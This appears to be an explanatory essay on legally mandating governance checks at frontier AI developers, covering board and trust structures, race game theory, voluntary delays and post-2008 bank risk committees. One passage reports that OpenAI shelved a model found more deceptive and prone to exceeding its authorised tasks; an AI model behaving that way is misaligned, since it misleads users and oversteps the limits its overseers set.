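# Requiring frontier AI developers by law to have internal governance checks

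## What counts as a governance requirement

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. A governance check is an arrangement that lets someone other than the chief executive or the controlling owner see, question or stop a decision, such as a board committee that reviews safety or a group of outside trustees who choose the board. Some of these companies already have such checks, most of them voluntary, and some people want the law to require them of every frontier developer. Defining what such a law would contain takes some care, because rules about AI models can look much like rules about the companies that make them.

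### Who can stop a release

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and its safety staff want to delay its release for more testing. Sharma (2026) describes the commercial pressures in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*: the company has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. If the chief executive wants to go ahead, who can insist on the delay?

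In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which oversees the company and hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive runs everything else, including the safety staff. Safety staff can object to a decision, but only the board can overrule the chief executive. To do so, it has to hear of the objection and then make its own decision hold. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the episode tested whether a board could enforce its most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, rather than whether it could veto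 a decision on safety grounds.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. This protects directors legally if they give up profit for safety, but it does not require them to hold back any particular model, and it gives the safety staff no vote.

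The other feature is shares with extra votes. Each share usually carries one vote, but founders can keep a class of shares that carries more, and they increasingly do. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A controlling founder is one whose shares carry enough votes to choose the board, and who can therefore replace a board that disagrees.

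### The checks that developers have now

Anthropic changed its voting structure to list its shares in November 2026. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Shareholders at large elect the other three directors. In those elections, a single special share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which cites the final prospectus. Before the listing, holders of common stock filled two of those three seats and outside investors with preferred stock filled the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The listing therefore left the trust's majority unchanged and strengthened the founders' control over the other three seats.

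Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so their influence runs mainly through the directors they pick. For one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put it to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts any "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the independent trust controls the board, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

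None of this settles who decides on a release. Anthropic covers that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its safety framework (a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models). Sharma reports that, under the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. This is a real check, but the company wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a question.

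The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but appoints and removes all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general. But normally an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a designated stand-in makes the decision. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

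Other developers have more conventional corporate structures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls the company through shares that carry ten votes each. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Safety staff at Meta or xAI who want to stop a release that the founder wants will have to persuade him. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet, so DeepMind's head answers to executives and directors who also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

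These arrangements differ in strength as well as in form. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's earlier charter gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain board actions, which let them learn of those decisions beforehand. OpenAI's advisory group can question a decision, while its safety committee has the much rarer power to stop one.

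### Rules about companies and rules about models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks checks of this sort should go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that AI companies need "more separation of power and accountability than is typical for private entities", and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. But he left it to the industry to explore stronger mechanisms. He asked legislators instead to require that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

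That is a product requirement, a legal duty about the model itself. A governance requirement is a legal duty about how a company is organised and who answers for its decisions. In practice, the two differ in what an inspector would have to examine. An inspector enforcing Amodei's testing rule would examine the model, and would not need to know whether the developer has a safety committee or whether the chief executive overruled anybody before the test. Enforcing a governance requirement would mean reading the company's charter, organisation chart and meeting minutes.

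Reporting duties and liability after harm also fall outside the definition by the same test. Under a reporting duty, such as the prompt reporting of safety incidents that Amodei also wants, an inspector examines the incidents and the reports. Under liability, a court examines the damage and its causes. The court may well ask who ignored which warning, and the prospect of a large payout gives a chief executive a reason to listen to the safety staff beforehand, but the law leaves the company to decide how to make that happen.

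Some rules combine product and governance requirements. "No release until the model passes this test" is a product requirement. If the rule also requires an officer who does not report to the chief executive to certify the pass, that part is a governance requirement.

The duty must also be legally binding. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord deals with governance, including internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A signatory that dissolves its oversight committee would break its promise without breaking the law, unless the government gives the accord legal force, which *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported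 the White House was considering.

### Five kinds of governance requirement

One kind of governance requirement, a *structure* requirement, obliges a company to have a certain body. For example, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A law could require every developer to have a similar committee. An inspector could confirm in minutes that the committee exists, but would need far longer to find out whether it does anything.

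A *persons* requirement makes a named individual accountable for some area, or requires a regulator to vet whoever takes the post. For example, a law could require developers to have a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under a vetting rule, the company could no longer decide alone who is fit for it.

A *process* requirement sets steps that a decision must go through, typically a sign-off before release. Anthropic's rule that the board and the trust must both approve certain risk reports would be a process requirement if it were written into a statute. Sharma proposes another for companies to adopt, under which anyone who overrides a pause would have to record their name and reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot release first and explain later.

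A *disclosure* requirement makes the company publish its arrangements. The AI example here is an actual law, though an old one written for investors. In early October 2026, loops noted that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was still not public. Later that month the company filed it with the US securities regulator, as part of the registration required before a public sale of shares. Outsiders could then learn, for instance, that shareholders can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

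An *ownership* requirement limits who may control the company. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general comes close to one because it keeps the power to appoint directors with the foundation, but it binds only OpenAI.

The kinds of requirement depend on one another, so a bill can contain several and still not change who controls a release. In the earlier example, the safety staff want to hold back a model. A law that only creates a safety committee does not affect that release unless the committee hears of the problem and the release has to wait for its consent, which takes a process requirement. If the chief executive can dismiss the person who withholds consent, the law may also need a persons requirement. And if a controlling founder can replace the whole board, only an ownership requirement addresses that power.

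### Two hard cases

A law could require a developer only to describe its governance. The state transparency laws that Amodei says Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois come close to this. A company whose chief executive decides everything could comply with a description-only law by publicly saying so in one sentence, so such a law may not seem to be a governance requirement at all.

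A legal duty to describe internal governance is the weakest kind of governance requirement. It counts as one because it concerns how the company is organised, and an inspector would have to compare the description with the charter and the minutes. It also has some value. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they have to make so little public. But the duty doesn't create a check where none existed. It is much stronger if the law also obliges the company to act as described, because a voluntary check then becomes binding for as long as the description stands. Even then, the company can lawfully publish a description of weaker checks the next year.

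The second case is an outside evaluator who works inside the company but has no power to stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how they are trained. Anthropic gave evaluators this access voluntarily, and they had begun work by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

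A law that compelled developers to admit evaluators would be a governance requirement, part structure and part process, because seeing and questioning are enough for a governance check as defined above. Such a law resembles a reporting duty, but a company filing a report chooses what to write, whereas an evaluator in the building may see a problem before anyone has decided how to present it.

The strength of this check would depend on who reads the private evaluator's reports. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors work for an agency that can give the bank orders, and a private evaluator does not. If only the chief executive reads the reports, the safety staff in the example gain an ally but no one who can overrule the chief executive. If the reports also go to directors, trustees or a regulator with the power to halt a release,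 those people learn of the staff's objection while they can still act on it.

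## The argument that only law can protect governance checks from competition

The usual case for making voluntary governance checks compulsory is that competition will otherwise wear them away. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describes the process: cautious developers slow down to honour their own commitments, less scrupulous ones press ahead, and the cautious ones may eventually give in to survive. Ayobami wanted binding risk levels and safeguards, which are mostly product requirements, but the same reasoning applies to governance checks. Spelled out, it has five premises:

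1. Governance checks cost a company speed, money or freedom of action.
2. Companies drop costly checks when their rivals lack them.
3. No private means, such as an industry agreement or pressure from investors, holds the checks in place.
4. A law can reach every rival that matters.
5. A law can specify checks that keep their substance once they are compulsory.

If all five claims are true, only law can protect the checks. The first three are about how companies behave without regulation. Game theory and the events of 2026 bear on these. The last two are about what legislation can do, and they need separate evidence, such as how far a statute reaches and what happened when governments imposed governance requirements on banks and nuclear operators. Even if competition destroyed all voluntary checks, a law that missed a major rival or produced only paperwork would not restore them.

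### What a check costs

Some checks burden developers very little. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask developers to start by publishing who has the power to stop a release and recording each major decision under a named person. This takes some money and invites scrutiny. But it doesn't reveal what a company's models can do or slow the company down, so a developer could do it alone without falling behind.

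A board safety committee also places little burden on a company until it blocks something. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold its next model to a higher safety standard gives an idea of how large that burden can be, although the chief executive announced the decision and no committee had forced it on him. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

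An internal check puts a company at a disadvantage mainly when it blocks or delays a decision, so a company under competitive pressure has little reason to abolish its committee. It has more reason to appoint members who rarely object, or to narrow the list of decisions they review.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how competition could have this effect. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep a check that sometimes delays a release. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

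| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A drops its checks** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. A therefore drops its checks whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same for the same reason. Each earns 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept their checks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that term for the AI companies' situation.

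If the law penalizes dropping the checks, a company that drops them while its rival keeps them gets 8 minus the expected penalty, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping them once that penalty exceeds 2. If the rival has dropped its checks, an expected penalty above 1 is enough. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the checks the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator that catches one violation in ten needs a fine above 20. An expected penalty of 1.5 would be too low, because a company would still do better by dropping its checks when its rival has them. It would do better by keeping them only when its rival does not, so the likely result is one company with checks and one without.

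The two companies could penalize cheating themselves, without a government. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to drop its checks for good once the other does. A company that cheats then gets 8 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But the threat works only if each company notices when the other cheats and both expect many more rounds. A chief executive who believes that the first company to automate AI research will win for good has little reason to worry about retaliation.

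The game changes if a company that drops its checks while its rival keeps them earns 5 instead of 8, perhaps because customers and recruits prefer the rival. Keeping the checks then earns a company 6 rather than 5 if its rival keeps them too, while dropping them earns it 4 rather than 3 if its rival drops them. Each company therefore wants to do what the other does, and will keep its checks if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Credible mutual assurance is enough to protect the checks, without a penalty. An outside auditor whom both companies trust might provide that assurance.

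So the second premise depends on how much a company gains by being the only one without checks. Nobody has measured that for frontier developers, and it probably varies by check.

### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on another team's safe victory falls from 1 when there is no "enmity" between teams to 0 when there is full enmity.

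If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team in equilibrium chooses a precaution equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a precaution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams each choose one quarter, and the chance rises to 75%. But if two teams have an enmity of only one half, both take full precautions.

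As in the first game, competition reduces safety. But here teams cut precautions by degrees, and can keep them all even without a penalty for cutting them, because a team that wins recklessly also suffers the disaster. The model therefore supports a milder version of the second premise, in which competition weakens checks by an amount that depends on the number of rivals, their hostility, and how much skill matters relative to risk-taking.

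Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When two teams with full enmity can see each other's capability, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead without falling behind. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. In the assurance game, by contrast, information about a rival's checks allows a company to keep its own. A rule that made developers' governance public, but not their technical progress, would avoid this conflict, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this kind of publication.

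In the model, there is one race with one winner, and the winner shares in any disaster it causes. Real developers sell many AI systems over many years, and much of the harm from a bad release may fall on people outside the company, which would give the company less reason to be cautious than a team has in the model.

### Commitments that gave way

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence for the second premise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Ayobami points to a footnote in version 2.1 that, by 2025, already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or nearly reached, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that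 stopping would not help anyone, and that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

A company in the first game would reason almost exactly this way. But a company that wanted to drop the promise for other reasons would say the same thing, so the explanation alone cannot show that competition was the cause. It is also informative that Anthropic gave up the promise that could have delayed its work by months, but kept the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board's safety committee, which are little burden until they refuse something.

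The episode also tested a claim that Anthropic had made about legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic had endorsed it, arguing that putting existing practices into law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, because Anthropic had kept that policy voluntary and written a separate document to comply with the law. A duty to publish makes it harder to drop a check quietly, but it deters a developer from doing so openly only through embarrassment, which was not enough in this case.

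Some in the industry have made similar arguments. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing down, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026).

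The chief executives followed in September, when Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but left the details open. According to the summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who collected these statements, a company can slow only its own work, and one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

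These statements deserve some skepticism, because the people who say a company cannot slow down alone benefit if the public believes them and doesn't blame them for going fast. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei was very concerned about the race but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The statements are also about the pace of development, which is the hardest thing for a company to give up. An executive who cannot pause development for six months alone may well be able to keep a safety committee.

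### Delays that nobody required

Both leading developers then voluntarily slowed down, at least a little. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. No law required this, and OpenAI was in a close race. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

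This counts against the second premise, but less than it might seem to, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to withhold it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a company withheld a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

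Anthropic's training delay looks closer to that, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay will hold Anthropic back. One reader suggested that the company might have finished training some models and be using its computers for the next stage of work on them, in which case the delay would not set it back much.

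The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic continued its other research.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, and estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect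 is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

The two-to-three-day figure measures the benefit to the world, not the loss to Anthropic. The company's loss is a later model and any sales that go to competitors in the meantime, which could be large even if the benefit is tiny. The second premise is about the company's loss, so the delay may be stronger evidence against it than the forecast suggests. The figure is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that voluntary restraint will gain much time.

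Both delays are also limited as evidence because, under the companies' normal procedures, the chief executive makes such decisions alone or has a large part in them. The delays show that a leader will sometimes give something up for safety, but not that a check would survive if it stopped a leader who wanted to go ahead.

### Private ways to hold a check in place

In the first game, a private arrangement can preserve the checks if it imposes a penalty of more than 2 for dropping them, or if it reduces the payoff of 8 to less than 6. The most obvious candidate is an industry agreement such as the White House accord. Mascellino lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. If the situation is an assurance game and the auditors'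 findings reach the other signatories, such an agreement might be enough to preserve the checks.

If competition between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma, the accord lacks a penalty for those who defect. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf similarly complains that Anthropic's embedded evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, have no government penalties behind them.

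Companies could write penalties into a contract. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. In the simplest version, the pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Stronger versions use an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. The paper names antitrust law as a main obstacle.

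American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks like one. A good motive is not a reliable defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would endanger the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

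Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to agreements on governance checks. An agreement that every company will have a safety committee does not limit what anyone may build or sell, and industries often set common standards lawfully. The legal risk is much greater if companies also agree on the results of those checks, such as a promise that all of them will hold back a product if one company's committee objects.

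Investors could insist on checks, but they have instead funded companies to move fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs revenue soon. But investors did not punish the training delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a delay that may cost little, but it does not fit the view that shareholders always force a company to hurry.

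Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing losses, and they can make good governance a condition of cover. But a developer can go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it. Insurers also pay only up to the policy limit, so their conditions will reflect smaller losses rather than catastrophes that exceed it. Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks at all. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies they sell to businesses.

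Among the alternatives to law, reputation has the best record. Amodei calls his theory of it the "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors a false idea of how important the practice is.

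The spread of embedded evaluators is better evidence. Altman promised to admit them to OpenAI in the same month that Anthropic made its commitment, although no law required it. One would expect this if a company gains little by being the only one without a check, at least when the check is visible and not burdensome, but not if it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Reputation does less to hold developers to promises that few people follow closely. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and limits. Ayobami notes that Google had committed to reporting such information publicly. And Anthropic's reputation did not stop it from dropping its pause commitments. Amodei also wants legislation, rather than relying on reputation alone.

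### The board that OpenAI's own people defeated

Another objection is more serious because it would hold even if the game described the industry perfectly. The pressure that reversed Altman's dismissal in November 2023 came from within OpenAI and from its backers. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had invested about $13 billion in the company and had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

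The OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman would not have survived even if a law had already obliged Google, Meta and Anthropic to have equally independent boards. OpenAI's employees would still have wanted him back, their shares would still have been at risk, and Microsoft would still have had a large investment to protect.

A defender of the argument can reply that competition still played a part. The employees' threat was credible because another company was ready to pay them, and the shares were valuable because OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. That is true, but a mandate on every developer would change neither fact. The employees were threatening to follow a leader, and they could have followed him to a company with an equally independent board.

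A law might have helped in another way, by requiring a regulator's approval before the company reinstated a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed, or by protecting the directors from removal for a time. Such rules would defend a check against the company's own staff and owners. They would be needed because insiders can undo a check, a reason that is separate from any claim about competition and is not among the five premises. Even then, no law could have made the employees stay. The case is also limited as evidence, since the dismissal was not about the safety of a model, and a board with a clearer reason might have kept more of the staff on its side.

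### "Only law works" and "law helps"

People who argue for a mandate often claim that only law can keep governance checks in place. That claim depends on the third premise being true in full, which the evidence does not support. Evaluators spread from one company to another without a statute, and OpenAI held back a model that had failed the company's own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms, in fields from football to arms inspection, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

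The record gives much better support to the other claim, that law helps. Private pressure seems to protect checks that are easy to keep, visible or good for business. It did not protect Anthropic's promise to pause, which was the most burdensome commitment in any of these cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks, and that statute later made it binding. A law could add a penalty where private pressure falls short, or give each company confidence that the others are keeping their checks.

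The difference between the games affects how many companies a law has to cover. In the first game, suppose the penalty applies to A but not to B, perhaps because B is abroad. A keeps its checks and earns 3, B drops its own and earns 8, and A is worse off than it was with no law. In the assurance game, the same law leads both companies to keep their checks. Once B knows that A must keep its checks, B earns 6 by keeping its own and only 5 by dropping them. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be sensible to begin with domestic regulation before any international agreement. For governance checks, that plan is much safer if a company gains little from being the only one without them.

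## Mandatory risk committees in banks after 2008

The experience of American banks is evidence of what happens when a government makes a governance check compulsory. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress concluded that bank directors had failed to control the risks their banks were taking. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required large banks to have a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee the bank's risk-taking. Researchers have since had time to compare banks with and without these committees, and some banks that had them have failed.

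The law was meant to protect people outside the companies it covered, as a mandate for AI developers would be. Wishnick explains in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that a bank's shareholders keep the gains when a risky bet pays off, but other banks, the deposit insurance fund and the public bear part of the loss when one fails. Lehman Brothers, whose collapse deepened the 2008 crisis, raised its own risk limits several times as it neared insolvency, and its directors tolerated this. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell proposed risk committees for public companies in every industry, mainly to protect shareholders. Congress instead followed Senator Christopher Dodd, who wanted them at large financial companies to protect the financial system.

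### What the rule requires

Section 165(h) of the Act makes the committee responsible for overseeing risk management across the whole company. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex firm. The section leaves the number of independent directors to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which supervises the holding companies that own banks. The Fed filled in the details in 2014 in a set of rules called Regulation YY.

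*Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), in the government's online code (eCFR), gives the rules for the largest companies as of July 2026. The risk committee's only job must be to oversee risk management, and it must report directly to the full board. It must meet at least once a quarter and keep full records, including its decisions. Its chair must be a director who has not worked for the company in the past three years, is not a close relative of a recent executive officer, and counts as independent under securities rules. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, but the others need not be experts.

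The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees its risk limits and checks that the business keeps to them. This officer reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the committee must review the officer's reports at least quarterly. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the risks. At an AI developer, a similar dual reporting line would help safety staff who want to delay a release, because the law would require the head of safety to report to someone besides the chief executive.

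The committee has more power to learn about decisions than to stop them. It approves the company's risk policies and oversees how managers apply them, but no particular loan or trade needs its consent. The rule also does not say who may dismiss the chief risk officer, and some banks have decided this themselves. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) report in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that Bank of America's committee approves the officer's appointment and removal, while Huntington Bancshares' committee makes both decisions itself.

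Regulation YY's rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, are its closest equivalent to a sign-off before release. They require senior managers to approve new products and business lines before launch and to consider whether the effect on liquidity is within the limits the board has accepted. An AI law could also require approval before release, but to provide a check on management, it would have to give the decision to someone other than senior managers.

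Wishnick complains that for other risks, the Fed specified meetings, reports and policies without telling the committee to keep the bank safe. He found that ten of the committee charters at the 16 largest banking companies the Fed supervises mention neither the bank's safety or soundness nor financial stability.

### Which banks the rule covers

The asset thresholds above which the rules apply have changed since 2014. The original rule required a committee at publicly traded holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets. An earlier wording of the regulation, in LegalFix's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, applied the fuller set of duties from $50 billion. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for a mandatory committee to $50 billion. It also raised the general threshold for section 165's stricter standards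 to $250 billion, the figure now in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §5365*. The Fed can apply those standards to smaller companies, and still applies many of them from $100 billion.

| Holding company's assets | Before the 2018 law | Under the revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Risk committee, if publicly traded | No requirement |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Risk committee, chief risk officer and liquidity duties | Risk committee and chief risk officer |
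| $100 billion or more | Risk committee, chief risk officer and liquidity duties | The same |

According to the Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), a growing company's duties begin in the ninth quarter after its average assets reach $50 billion, which gives it roughly two years to comply.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has proposed a larger rollback. Under the "heightened standards" guidelines it adopted in 2014, a bank should have a written risk framework with separate roles for business units, independent risk managers and internal auditors. It should also have at least two independent directors and a board that questions management and opposes it when necessary. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for these guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would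 cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026).

The OCC says in the Federal Register (2025) that the standards are so prescriptive and burdensome that only the largest and most complex banks may justify them. Under the proposed change, it could still apply them to a smaller bank in extraordinary circumstances. The OCC's list of final rules did not yet include the change on 1 September 2026. Even if the OCC adopts it, the holding company of a $600 billion bank will still need a risk committee under Regulation YY.

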